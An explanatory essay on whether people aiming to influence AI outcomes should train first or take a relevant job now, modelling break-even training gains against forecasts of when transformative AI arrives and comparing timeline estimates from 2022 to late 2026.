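# Discounting the value of career investment by the probability of early transformative AI

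## The choice between training and working now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation dramatically, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress or by gaining the power to take control from humans. People who want to influence how that change turns out do AI safety research, draft rules for governments, write for the public, or run the organisations that employ such people. At some point, most of them must choose between taking a relevant job now and training for some years first so they can do a better job later. The benefits of training come late, and transformative AI may arrive before they do. One way to account for this is to discount those benefits, counting them at less than full value because they may come too late to matter. Career advisers and researchers have built simple models that do this, and the models' results depend mainly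 on a few assumptions.

Forecasts of AI progress vary enough that people can disagree about the risk of finishing training too late. Qureshi (2026), summarising an interview with Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI systems will have automated AI research and development by the end of 2028. Todd's own scenarios for a different milestone, AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, range from a couple of years to a few decades. A two-year degree could be a good investment on the longest of these timelines and worthless on the shortest.

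The models apply only to people who want to affect how AI turns out. People who train for a higher salary, out of love for the subject, or to work on a slower-moving problem have other things to weigh. 80,000 Hours, in *How to get good at something useful*, judges that the best opportunities in global health and climate change are disappearing only gradually, so a decade of preparation could easily make sense there if the world stays fairly normal.

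### Impact, career capital and timelines

Impact here means the good that a person's work does, which 80,000 Hours, in *What is social impact?*, defines roughly as how many people's lives someone improves and by how much, over the long term. Since nobody knows what an action will achieve, the stricter version of the definition uses expected value. It multiplies the benefit of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and compares the total with what would have happened otherwise. For someone who works on AI, much of the benefit may be a slightly lower chance of a catastrophe.

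Nobody can measure useful work in absolute terms, so the models set a person's yearly output in the job available today at 1 and express other outputs as multiples of it. An output of 1.3 means 30% more useful work in a year. A person's impact in a given year is their output times the year's weight, which is how much a unit of work done that year counts in expectation. In the simplest case, every year before transformative AI arrives has a weight of 1 and every year after has a weight of 0.

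Career capital is whatever puts a person in a better position to contribute later. 80,000 Hours divides it into five parts: skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and "runway", which is how long a person could live comfortably without an income. Runway counts because savings make it easier to take risks and change course. Jobs build career capital too, so the immediate path means taking the relevant job now and includes everything the person learns in it. The training gain is the percentage by which training raises yearly output above that path.

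Arrival is the date on which transformative AI first exists. Writers define it by different milestones, such as the automation of AI research or AI that beats humans at nearly all mental work. These milestones could be years apart, so a forecast means little unless the forecaster specifies which one it refers to. A timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date. Using a single year instead is much cruder, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

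### One year of training against a five-year horizon

A graduate with an offer of a junior job in AI policy could accept it, or she could train for a year, produce nothing useful in that time, and then start at a higher level. She assumes that transformative AI will arrive in exactly five years and that nothing she does after that will count. According to 80,000 Hours, a person who can spend one year becoming 30% more productive for the next four will, roughly speaking, come out ahead.

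If she starts working now, she produces 1 unit a year for five years, for a total of 5. If she trains, she produces nothing in the first year and 1.3 units in each of the other four, for a total of 5.2. Training comes out ahead by 0.2 units, or about ten weeks of output in the junior job. This small advantage disappears if transformative AI arrives a year earlier.

| Years until arrival | Total on the immediate path | Total with one year of training and a 30% gain |
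|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.7 |

Her total earnings with and without training are equal after four years and four months. If transformative AI arrives early, she loses at most the year's pay she gave up to train, while if it arrives late, she earns the extra 30% for as long as she keeps working.

Todd gave a lower figure in a May 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. He said that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive makes up for the lost work after roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. That is slightly too optimistic. A graduate who gives up a year of work and then produces 20% more each year needs five years after the training to break even, or six in all. Over a five-year horizon, she would produce the equivalent of 4.8 years of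 work, compared with 5 if she had skipped the training. His advice still holds for anyone who does a little useful work while training or whose gain is somewhat larger than 20%, and Todd says many people can gain more than that.

### The break-even gain

The same comparison works for training of any length and for any view of the future. Write T for the total weight of the training years and L for the total weight of the years after them. Write a for the fraction of the immediate path's output that the person still produces while training, and g for the training gain. Then:

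1. The immediate path yields T + L.
2. Training yields a × T + (1 + g) × L.
3. The two are equal when g × L = (1 − a) × T, so the break-even gain is (1 − a) × T / L.

The left side of the equation in the third line is the extra impact after training, and the right side is the impact the person gives up during training. Training is worth it when the gain exceeds the break-even figure.

In the graduate's case a is 0, T is 1 and L is 4, so the break-even gain is 1/4, or 25%. Her 30% gain exceeds this. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, June 2026) considers a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028 and makes its holder 40% more impactful per year than someone who went straight into an entry-level policy job. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the choice is between seven years of work and five years of better work, which tlevin calls "a perfect tie".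 The formula also gives a tie, since two years of training divided by five years of work is a break-even gain of 40%.

With a fixed horizon and no output during training, the break-even gain depends only on the length of the training and the number of years until arrival:

| Years until arrival | One year of training | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 67% | 400% |
| 7 | 17% | 40% | 133% |
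| 10 | 11% | 25% | 67% |
| 20 | 5% | 11% | 25% |
| 40 | 3% | 5% | 11% |

The bottom row shows an ordinary career with no deadline, in which almost any useful course is worth taking. With a horizon of five years, a four-year programme would have to make a person five times as productive to be worth the time. Short training is much easier to justify at short horizons. 80,000 Hours describes how Daniel Ziegler studied deep reinforcement learning with a housemate for six weeks and then got a research engineering job on OpenAI's safety team. Over a five-year horizon, six weeks of training would need to raise productivity by only about 2.4% to make up for the time spent.

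To show that a 30% gain is achievable, 80,000 Hours notes that college graduates earn around 50% more than high school graduates, though it grants that income is an imperfect measure. But college usually takes four years, and a 50% gain makes up for four lost years only after eight years of work. A high school graduate who produces nothing while studying would therefore need transformative AI to be at least twelve years away. The gain can also vary greatly from year to year. The economist Bryan Caplan, cited in a note by 80,000 Hours, found that the final year of college raises earnings by roughly 30% and each of the first three by only about 6%. On those figures, a student with one year left should finish the degree even with a five-year horizon, whereas a year that adds 6% takes almost seventeen years of work to make up for. Caplan's explanation is that employers pay for the certificate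 regardless of the skills behind it. A certificate helps someone who wants to influence AI only if it gives them access to a position they need.

### Where each assumption enters

The formula is useful because it separates two kinds of assumption. Beliefs about the world change the weights, T and L. If the graduate replaces her fixed deadline with a yearly chance of arrival, each later year counts for a little less, because arrival may have come first. If she thinks part of her impact will remain possible after arrival, the years beyond that date get some weight instead of none. If she thinks work has more leverage when AI comes soon, meaning that a unit of it changes the outcome more, near years gain weight relative to distant ones. How much work she does in a year depends instead on how quickly she learns, in training and on the job, which g and a represent.

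tlevin's master's degree example shows how much changing the weights alone can affect the choice. tlevin kept the gain from the degree at 40% throughout. With a single arrival date for transformative AI, the degree tied with working now. With a spread of dates, the degree came out barely ahead, and it led by a clearer margin once the weights followed the dates at which people will make the most important decisions about AI. When the weights also included leverage, the degree came out behind.

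Only the ratio of the weights matters. Someone who comes to believe that all work on AI is ten times as valuable as they had thought should multiply T and L alike, which leaves the break-even gain unchanged. Urgency counts against training only if it makes the years of training matter more than the years after. If the graduate's first year counts twice as much as each later one, her break-even gain rises from 25% to 50%, and if it counts half as much, it falls to 12.5%. 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect the later years to count more. It argues that the most consequential moments will probably come when truly advanced systems go into use across society, perhaps irreversibly, or when governments sign key treaties, and that people should aim to be in the best possible position before then. In The Cognitive Revolution, Todd likewise explains that by "timeline" he means the years in which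 a person can have the most impact. For someone focused on AI, he thinks, these are probably the years just before and after the development of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as a human across the board), though in a slow transition there might be plenty to do ten or fifteen years later.

It is easy to overstate g by forgetting how much people learn by starting work now. 80,000 Hours compares two years at a non-profit with two years at the consulting firm Deloitte followed by a move to the non-profit. The detour makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior post, and people may well learn more at the non-profit, where they study the problem itself and meet others who work on it. If the two options teach equally well, g is 0 and the detour isn't worthwhile, however late transformative AI arrives. The size of g also depends on career stage. Work skills tend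 to grow fastest between about 25 and 35, so the same year of study may do a lot for a new graduate and very little for a senior official, who would also give up far more in the meantime.

Part-time training lowers the gain needed to break even, because the trainee gives up less output. In the five-year case, a person who keeps half of their normal output while studying needs a gain of 12.5% instead of 25%. For Todd's 20% gain to break even over five years, the trainee has to keep a fifth of normal output, or about one working day a week.

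### What the simple version leaves out

The calculation treats output as flat before and after the training, but real careers rarely look like that. 80,000 Hours quotes American survey data in which earnings grow by about 6.5% a year between the ages of 18 and 24 and by 3.3% between 25 and 34. If the graduate's output in the junior job grew at 6.5% a year, she would produce 5.69 over five years instead of 5. Suppose she trains first, starts the job a year later, and produces 30% more than she would have at the same stage of the job. Her total is then 5.73, and the advantage of training falls from 0.2 to 0.04. If training instead raises her output 30% above what it would have been in the same calendar year, her total is 6.10, well above the 5.69 from working immediately. Any claim of a 30% gain should therefore specify the comparison. The formula measures the gain against the immediate path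 in the same year.

Adding up the years also assumes that only the total amount of work matters. In a note, 80,000 Hours accepts this for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), where what matters is how much gets done before artificial general intelligence. For communicators and people who build movements, early work counts for more because it brings in others who go on to do more. The formula can account for this only if it gives the early years a larger weight.

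The same note describes a single time horizon as a simplification and recommends imagining several scenarios, working out a horizon for each and taking the average. Suppose the graduate thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in fifteen. She then expects nine years of work if she starts now and eight if she trains for a year first, so the break-even gain is 1/8, or 12.5%, the same as for a certain nine-year horizon. Averaging the break-even gains instead would mislead her. They are 50% for the early date and 7% for the late one, and their average of 29% would put her off training that is well worth doing.

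The shortcut of using the average horizon fails when arrival might interrupt the training. Suppose a degree takes two years, and arrival is again equally likely to come after one year or after seventeen. The average horizon is still nine years, which would give a break-even gain of 2/7, or 29%. But if arrival comes after one year, she gives up only one year of work instead of two. The expected number of training years before arrival is 1.5 and the expected number of later years is 7.5, so the true break-even gain is 1.5/7.5, or 20%.

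## Replacing a fixed deadline with a yearly chance of arrival

Two possible dates are still a crude forecast, because transformative AI could arrive in any year. A simple way to allow for this is to assume the same chance of arrival every year. The yearly chance of arrival, written h, is the probability that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. The survival chance, written S, is the probability that it has not arrived by the start of a given year. If h is 5%, S is 100% for the first year, 95% for the second and about 90% for the third. For year n, S is (1 − h)^(n − 1).

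Even with a constant yearly chance of arrival, AI is more likely to arrive in an earlier year than in a later one. Today's probability that it arrives in a particular year is S × h, which is 5% for the first year but only 3.2% for the tenth, because AI may well have arrived before then.

If work done after arrival has no value, S is also the weight to give each year's work. At a 5% yearly chance of arrival, a unit of work done in year ten is worth 63% of a unit done now, because there is a 37% chance that transformative AI arrives first.

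The graduate with the policy job offer assumed that AI would arrive in exactly five years. Suppose she really means that it has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. A yearly chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/m) gives a 50% chance of arrival within m years, so for five years the yearly chance is about 13%. Over a 40-year career, the weights of the years after her training year add up to 6.7 instead of 4, so her break-even gain falls from 25% to 15%. Half of the probability lies beyond year five, some of it far beyond, and the average wait is nearly eight years.

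### A year's delay before a certain date

The change matters more for people whose output grows quickly. An example comes from an online forum for effective altruists (EAs), people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) considered whether someone should first spend a year recruiting others. On the usual argument, a year is 5% of a 20-year career, so the recruiter only has to bring in 0.05 of a "you-equivalent", a person who would do as much good as the recruiter, to make up for the lost year. tlevin objected that the year given up may be the last year of the career, when the person would have been most effective.

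In a footnote, tlevin estimated that a one-year delay reduces the lifetime impact of someone in policy by 10–20%. tlevin assumed that AI would arrive in roughly 20 years and that the person would get about four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling their impact.

With four promotions, a career has five levels. If each level lasts four years and yearly impact starts at 1 and triples with each promotion, the total over 20 years is 4 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81) = 484. Starting a year later delays every promotion by a year, so the person has only three years at the top level before transformative AI arrives. The total falls by 81 to 403, a loss of 17%, even though the first year of the original career contributed only 1 of the 484 units, or 0.2%.

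Other promotion sizes account for the rest of the range. If each promotion multiplies impact by 1.5, the delay reduces total impact by about 10%, and if each multiplies it by 5, the reduction is 20%. The loss can't exceed 25%, however large the promotions, because the person still gets three of the four years at the top level. If impact never grows, the loss is 5%. tlevin accepted that careers in technical research may be less back-loaded than careers in policy, in which case the loss would be smaller for them.

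### Todd's version, year by year

Two days later, Benjamin Todd replied that this model works only for someone who is certain that AI will arrive in 20 years. He wrote that for most people 20 years is a median, which leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later. Those later years add a lot of expected value, because the person would then be at their most productive. He suggested instead using a yearly chance of arrival of about 3.5% for even odds within 20 years, or about 6.5% for even odds within ten. He then tried 5% a year, with productivity growing 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level. On those assumptions, a one-year delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%.

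Todd's growth rate is almost the same as tlevin's, since tripling every four years amounts to 32% a year. With Todd's growth rate and a certain arrival after 20 years, the loss from a delay would be 17.5%. Todd's figure is lower even though his forecast is earlier, with a 5% yearly chance of arrival giving even odds within about 13 and a half years. With a 3.5% yearly chance, which gives a median of 20 years, the loss would be 5.7%.

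Todd did not state the career's length in the comment, but his figure fits a career of about 40 to 42 years, since 40 years gives a loss of 6.8% and 42 years gives 6.5%. The table shows selected years of a 41-year career. Expected impact is output multiplied by the survival chance.

| Year | Output | Survival chance | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 81% | 2.3 |
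| 10 | 10.6 | 63% | 6.7 |
| 15 | 39.4 | 49% | 19.2 |
| 19 | 100 | 40% | 39.7 |
| 25 | 100 | 29% | 29.2 |
| 30 | 100 | 23% | 22.6 |
| 41 | 100 | 13% | 12.9 |

Expected impact peaks in year 19, when output reaches its cap, and totals 736 over all 41 years. About 64% of the total comes after year 20, in years that would have no value under a fixed 20-year deadline. The person has only a 36% chance of working past year 20 before AI arrives, but output by then is high enough to outweigh those odds.

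Suppose the person starts a year late. Each year's work then happens a year later, when the survival chance is 5% lower, so the delay removes 5% of the 736 units, or about 37. The person also never does the work of the 41st year, because the career still ends on the same date. That removes another 12 units, after the 5% reduction. The total loss is 49 units, or 6.7%, of which 5 percentage points come from the yearly chance of arrival and 1.7 from the lost final year.

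### The general cost of a delay

The same reasoning works for any forecast and any career. Here v_n is the share of a career's expected impact that falls in year n if the person starts now, h_n is the yearly chance of arrival in year n, and N is the last year of the career.

1. A one-year delay moves the work of year n to year n + 1.
2. That work is lost if AI arrives in year n, so the expected loss is h_n × v_n.
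3. The work of year N has no later year to move to, so the person loses all of v_N.
4. The total cost is h_1 × v_1 + h_2 × v_2 + … + h_(N−1) × v_(N−1) + v_N.

A pure delay reduces the career's value by a share equal to the average yearly chance of arrival, weighted by how much of that value comes in each year, plus the share lost with the last year. If the yearly chance is a constant h, this simplifies to h + (1 − h) × v_N.

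A certain deadline is the special case in which the yearly chance of arrival is zero until the final year. The loss is then the final year's share of total output, which depends heavily on growth. Over 20 years, that share is 5% if output is flat, 8.5% if output grows by 6.5% a year (the rate that 80,000 Hours quotes for young American workers), and 17.5% on Todd's growth path.

If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, growth in output hardly changes the loss from a delay. At 5% a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of a 41-year career by 5.7% if output is flat and by 6.7% if it grows 30% a year. Delaying any year's work by a year reduces its value by the same 5%, and growth affects only the smaller loss at the end of the career.

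tlevin replied to Todd that the flaw in using a single date had already occurred to him. He had tried to model the uncertainty in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool for uncertain quantities, but the values made no sense and he gave up. It is easy to go wrong here. Averaging the percentages lost for each possible arrival date is the same kind of mistake as averaging break-even gains, and on Todd's assumptions it gives about 25%, almost four times the correct answer. A delay wipes out the whole career if AI arrives in the first year, and costs more than 20% of it for any arrival date up to year 19, but most of the careers that end so early contain little impact to lose. The correct method is to divide the expected loss by the expected total.

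### When the risk starts low and rises

tlevin also doubted that the yearly chance should be constant. In 2022 he thought the conventional view was that the risk would be fairly low for about a decade and then rise in the 2030s. A flat 5% would then discount work done before the 2030s too heavily. tlevin was comparing a year of building the AI safety community with starting a policy career immediately. Community building leads to technical research within a few years, so he thought the flat rate made it look worse than it was.

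Todd agreed that this could be a problem and changed the rate to 2% for the first ten years and 7% after that. The loss caused by a delay rose from 7% to 8%. The year-by-year calculation gives nearly the same result, 7.9% for a 41-year career.

The loss is larger even though the new forecast puts arrival later, with even odds after about 17 years instead of 13 and a half. A person on Todd's growth path expects to achieve only 5% of their lifetime impact in the first ten years. The other 95% falls in years with a 7% chance of arrival, so the average yearly chance, weighted by impact, is 6.75%. The lost final year adds about 1.1 points.

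For a person whose output stays flat, the same change of forecast reduces the loss. Almost half of their expected impact falls in the first decade, when arrival is less likely, so the average yearly chance of arrival they face is only 4.7%.

| Forecast | Cost of a year's delay, flat output | Cost if output grows 30% a year to 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Certain arrival after 20 years | 5.0% | 17.5% |
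| 3.5% every year | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| 5% every year | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| 2% for ten years, then 7% | 5.1% | 7.9% |

Whether the new forecast favours community building depends on when the recruits do their work. Research done in year five counts for 13% more than it did at a flat 5%, and research done in year ten counts for 32% more. But the loss from delaying the policy career also grows, by about 22% in absolute terms. If the same rates apply to both, the new forecast strengthens the case for recruiting only if most of the recruits' work falls between roughly the eighth and the sixteenth year. Research that starts "in a few years" and tails off soon after would be too early. Todd normally treats movement building separately, with its own discount rate, because its value depends on how the movement will grow.

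Four years later, in the master's degree example, tlevin divided the future into four-year blocks that roughly match presidential administrations and credited the philosopher Toby Ord with the point that people should plan around a distribution.

### The gain that pays for a delay

Todd concluded that a one-year delay is worth it if it raises future productivity by about 7%, or if the person uses the year to explore and finds a path that is 7% better. He thought this "might be pretty achievable". A delayed career keeps 93.4% of its value, so it has to be 1/0.934 times as productive, or 7.1% better, to make up for the delay. With tlevin's original numbers, the improvement would have to be 20%.

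These percentages compare the two careers at the same stage, not in the same calendar year, and the difference is large when output grows quickly. Someone who starts a year late and is 7% better at every stage is still about 18% behind in any calendar year of the climb, because the person who started at once has had an extra year of growth. The delayed person pulls ahead only in year 20, once both have reached their peak, and makes up the accumulated shortfall only in year 30. At a 5% yearly chance of arrival, there is a 77% chance that AI arrives before year 30 begins. A delay that breaks even in expectation therefore leaves the person worse off about three times in four, with large gains in the remaining cases offsetting those losses.

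The 7% gain must also apply to peak output. If the year of training only speeds up the climb to the same peak of 100, it must raise output by about 31% at each stage to break even. That is slightly more than the 30% a person gains from a year on the job, so in this case training is worthwhile only if people learn faster in it than at work.

Delaying for a short trial loses much less value than delaying for a full year. tlevin recommended trying technical research for a few months, and a three-month delay reduces expected value by about 1.7% on Todd's assumptions and 4.2% with a certain 20-year deadline. If the trial has a one in ten chance of revealing a path that is 20% better, it is worth 2% on average, which justifies it under Todd's forecast but not under the fixed deadline. If the best paths are several times better than the rest, as tlevin believed, the trial is worthwhile on either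 forecast.

A trial may also build less career capital than people expect. Locke_USA, a commenter who had worked in policy for more than three years, warned that three months of studying AI safety alone would be of little use for a policy career and might hurt it by leaving a strange gap on a CV. The commenter added that people can learn technical subjects while working in policy, and should wait until their work calls for it. If that is right, the trial delays the person without any benefit.

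tlevin withdrew the post's main recommendation in May 2023 and now thought that most people early in their careers should try to contribute to AI governance. The reason he gave was that governance had come to seem more tractable and alignment research less so. This changed his view of which career to choose, while the arithmetic of delay stayed the same.

### How the numbers have aged

The rates in this exchange reflect the forecasts of 2022, and some forecasts at the time put transformative AI even later. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a survey of machine learning researchers whose combined answers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2059. A 50% chance within 37 years implies a yearly chance of just under 2%, and on Todd's growth path a year's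 delay would then mean a loss of a little less than 5%.

Recent forecasts have far shorter timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Even a constant yearly chance of 20%, which implies a 50% chance of arrival within about three years, raises the loss from a year's delay to 20% on Todd's growth path. That is the top of tlevin's original range, and almost none of it comes from losing the final year.

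## How the shape of the forecast changes the discount

Someone with a full forecast of the arrival date can read the survival chance for any year directly from it, so they don't need a yearly chance of arrival. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023), by Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, is an early example. It uses a forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The median date was July 2027, with a 41% chance of a date after January 2029, six years away at the time, and a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived.

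Lawsen left out that 9% and divided 41 by 91, which gives a 45% chance that AGI would still be in the future after six years. If work done after AGI is useless, which he thought very unlikely, a career delayed by six years keeps 45% of its value. The delay is then worthwhile only if it multiplies the person's impact by more than about 2.2. That multiple is 1/S, which equals the break-even gain plus 1 when the whole payoff comes at a single moment.

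A career's impact is spread over decades, though, so 45% is too low. The Metaculus users also gave an 11% chance that AGI would not arrive before 2050. Their forecasts imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 12% until 2029 and only about 6% from then until 2050. If output is flat over a 40-year career, the first six years account for about 40% of the expected impact and the remaining years for about 60%. Someone who gives up those six years would have to be about 1.7 times as productive afterwards to have the same expected impact, not 2.2 times. Lawsen made a related point in reply to a commenter, writing that a doctorate is more like losing the most junior years of a career than delaying every year of it.

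### What happens when a forecast gets flatter

Lawsen then warned against taking the Metaculus numbers at face value, because nobody can predict this kind of event reliably. He thought this extra doubt should flatten the distribution, making it even less sensible to plan around a single date. He also accepted that a flatter distribution may put more weight on very early dates, which counts against waiting.

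Which effect is larger depends on whether the payoff comes before or after the median date. The table compares two forecasts with a median of five years. Both are bell curves when the wait is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

| Payoff in | Multiple needed if the 80% range is 2.6 to 9.5 years | Multiple needed if the 80% range is 9 months to 34 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.03 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 2.0 |
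| 10 years | 12 | 3.1 |

A flatter forecast makes a ten-year investment four times easier to justify and a two-year investment somewhat harder. Lawsen's six-year delay would have ended 18 months after the median date, so his argument supported the delay. The same argument makes a six-month course harder to justify, because a flat forecast puts some probability on the next few months.

### Ord's broad timelines

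Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) that everyone should have a flat forecast. He says informed people disagree too much for a narrow range of dates to be reasonable, because anyone who adopts one has to believe that peers with other views have almost no chance of seeing things more clearly. He adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad.

One of Ord's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines and founder of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the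 current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. On these figures, someone who planned only for the next term, the likeliest one, would have about a 65% chance of being wrong.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this milestone as the one that matters most for career planning, because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted. His median is 2038, his 80% range is 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives within five years.

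Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, including time to find a publisher and for people to read it. After *The Precipice*, he thought it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A 1 in 5 chance of being too late leaves the project with 80% of its value, so it has to be only 1.25 times as good as an option that takes effect immediately to be equally worthwhile.

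The 80% figure assumes that the book has its whole effect at the five-year mark. If it influences people evenly over the following ten years instead, the project keeps about 60% of its value on Ord's forecast, and the multiple it needs rises to about 1.7. That may still be easy to reach. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, since the best option is often several times better than the next. His forecast implies that a payoff ten years away keeps about 57% of its value, so an option three times better than the alternatives would still be well ahead after the discount. He doesn't expect the slower option to win more often because he also thinks that work done now is more valuable when few people are doing it.

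### The forecasts of late 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates much earlier in November 2026, after Ord's essay. The main cause was a report on the pace of research at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

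Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo, use two milestones. The earlier one is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027. The later milestone is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. They gave this the 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028 quoted earlier. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo had given nearly the same milestone a 27% chance by 2028.

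If transformative AI has a 35% chance of arriving before a payoff, the payoff must be 1.5 times as large to be worth waiting for, rising to 2.9 times at a 65% chance. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Someone who sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past 2027 would lower the range to 26–49% and the multiple to 1.4–2.0.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, likewise reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Other forecasters are less confident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The newsletter *AGI Timelines* reported that in February 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2031, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2027. The median for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, was around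 2027.

The table shows how many times larger a payoff must be to make up for a wait of one, two or five years from the date of each forecast. It assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival between the dates for which a forecaster gave a probability.

| Forecast | Milestone | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2023 (used by Lawsen) | AGI | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
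| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 1.5–2.9 | at least 1.5–2.9 | at least 1.5–2.9 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because they use different milestones. Mowshowitz points out that people use "timelines" for the time until an AI system has particular capabilities, until AI changes the physical world, until humans can no longer change the outcome, and until several other events. For a decision about training, the relevant date is when the person's own work stops mattering.

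The gap between superhuman AI researchers and AI that beats experts at everything could be long. People with long timelines often say it will be, because AI companies will have to collect data in other fields. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, so it has no bearing on that claim. Mowshowitz expects the gap to be short, since superhuman researchers would build better AI. If the gap is long, a course that ends in 2029 could come too late for an AI researcher but in time for someone training to work on how governments respond to AI.

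### Uncertainty about the yearly chance itself

If the 35–65% chance applied every year, a payoff five years away would have to be between 9 and 190 times as large as one today to be worth the same. These multiples are so extreme because the calculation assumes the yearly chance is known. Someone who is unsure of it should discount distant payoffs much less.

Suppose the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 20% or 3%, an average of 11.5%. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 500 at each rate, AI would still not have arrived after ten years in about 54 of those at 20% and 369 of those at 3%. A payoff in ten years therefore keeps 42% of its value. If the yearly chance were known to be 11.5%, the payoff would keep only 29%.

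| Payoff in | Value kept if the yearly chance is 20% or 3% | Value kept if it is certainly 11.5% | Probability that it is 3%, if AI has not arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | 89% | 55% |
| 2 years | 79% | 78% | 60% |
| 5 years | 59% | 54% | 72% |
| 10 years | 42% | 29% | 87% |
| 20 years | 28% | 9% | 98% |

Uncertainty about the yearly chance of transformative AI increases the weight on distant years, because a low rate raises the survival chance more than a high rate reduces it. Compared with 11.5%, a yearly chance of 3% adds 44 percentage points to the ten-year survival chance, while 20% removes only 19. The correct weight for a distant year is the average of the two survival chances, which is higher than the survival chance at the average rate.

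If AI hasn't arrived after ten years, the person is probably in a slow future, because in a fast one it would probably have arrived by then. The chance of arrival in the following year is therefore about 5% instead of 11.5%. Uncertainty about a constant yearly chance thus produces a forecast in which the chance falls over time.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern for money in 1998. If the right discount rate is constant but unknown, the effective rate for distant payoffs falls over time towards the lowest rate that might be correct, which is 3% in the example above. Christian Gollier later showed that averaging the future values of investments, instead of the present values of payoffs, leads to the opposite conclusion, and economists have debated which average is right. The debate doesn't affect survival chances, because the probability that AI has not arrived is the average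 of the probabilities under each possible rate.

Peter Sozou, also in 1998, applied the idea to hazards, such as the risk that a reward disappears before someone can collect it. Sozou assumed that the hazard rate follows an exponential distribution with average k, which makes low rates more likely than high ones. The chance that a reward survives t years is then 1/(1 + kt). This curve drops steeply at first and then levels off, and Sozou offered it as an explanation of why people and animals seem to discount delayed rewards this way. With k at 11.5% a year, a payoff keeps 47% of its value after ten years and 30% after twenty.

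Sozou's formula nearly matches the late part of Ord's forecast. With a median of 12 years, it gives an 11% chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, and Ord gives 10%. A constant yearly chance with the same median gives 0.3%. Sozou's formula fits the early part less well, giving a 20% chance of arrival within three years, compared with Ord's 10%. Ord's numbers imply a yearly chance of about 3.5% for the first three years, around 6.5% in the early and middle 2030s, and under 2% after 2038. This later fall makes investments that pay off in the 2040s look much better, but it has little effect on the value of those that pay off before 2038.

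The uncertainty can still matter for someone choosing a short course if a long career follows it. Suppose the graduate with the policy job offer has 40 working years ahead and her output would otherwise stay flat. If the yearly chance of transformative AI is known to be 11.5%, a year of full-time training must make her 13% more productive to break even. If the chance is equally likely to be 20% or 3%, the break-even gain falls to 8%, because at 3% she can expect many more years in which to use what she learned.

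### The extra value comes from late arrival

All of the improvement comes from futures where AI arrives slowly. If the graduate knew that the yearly chance was 20%, she would need a gain of 25%, but if she knew it was 3%, she would need only about 4%. A course that makes her 10% more productive is a good choice on her current beliefs, but a mistake if AI is coming fast.

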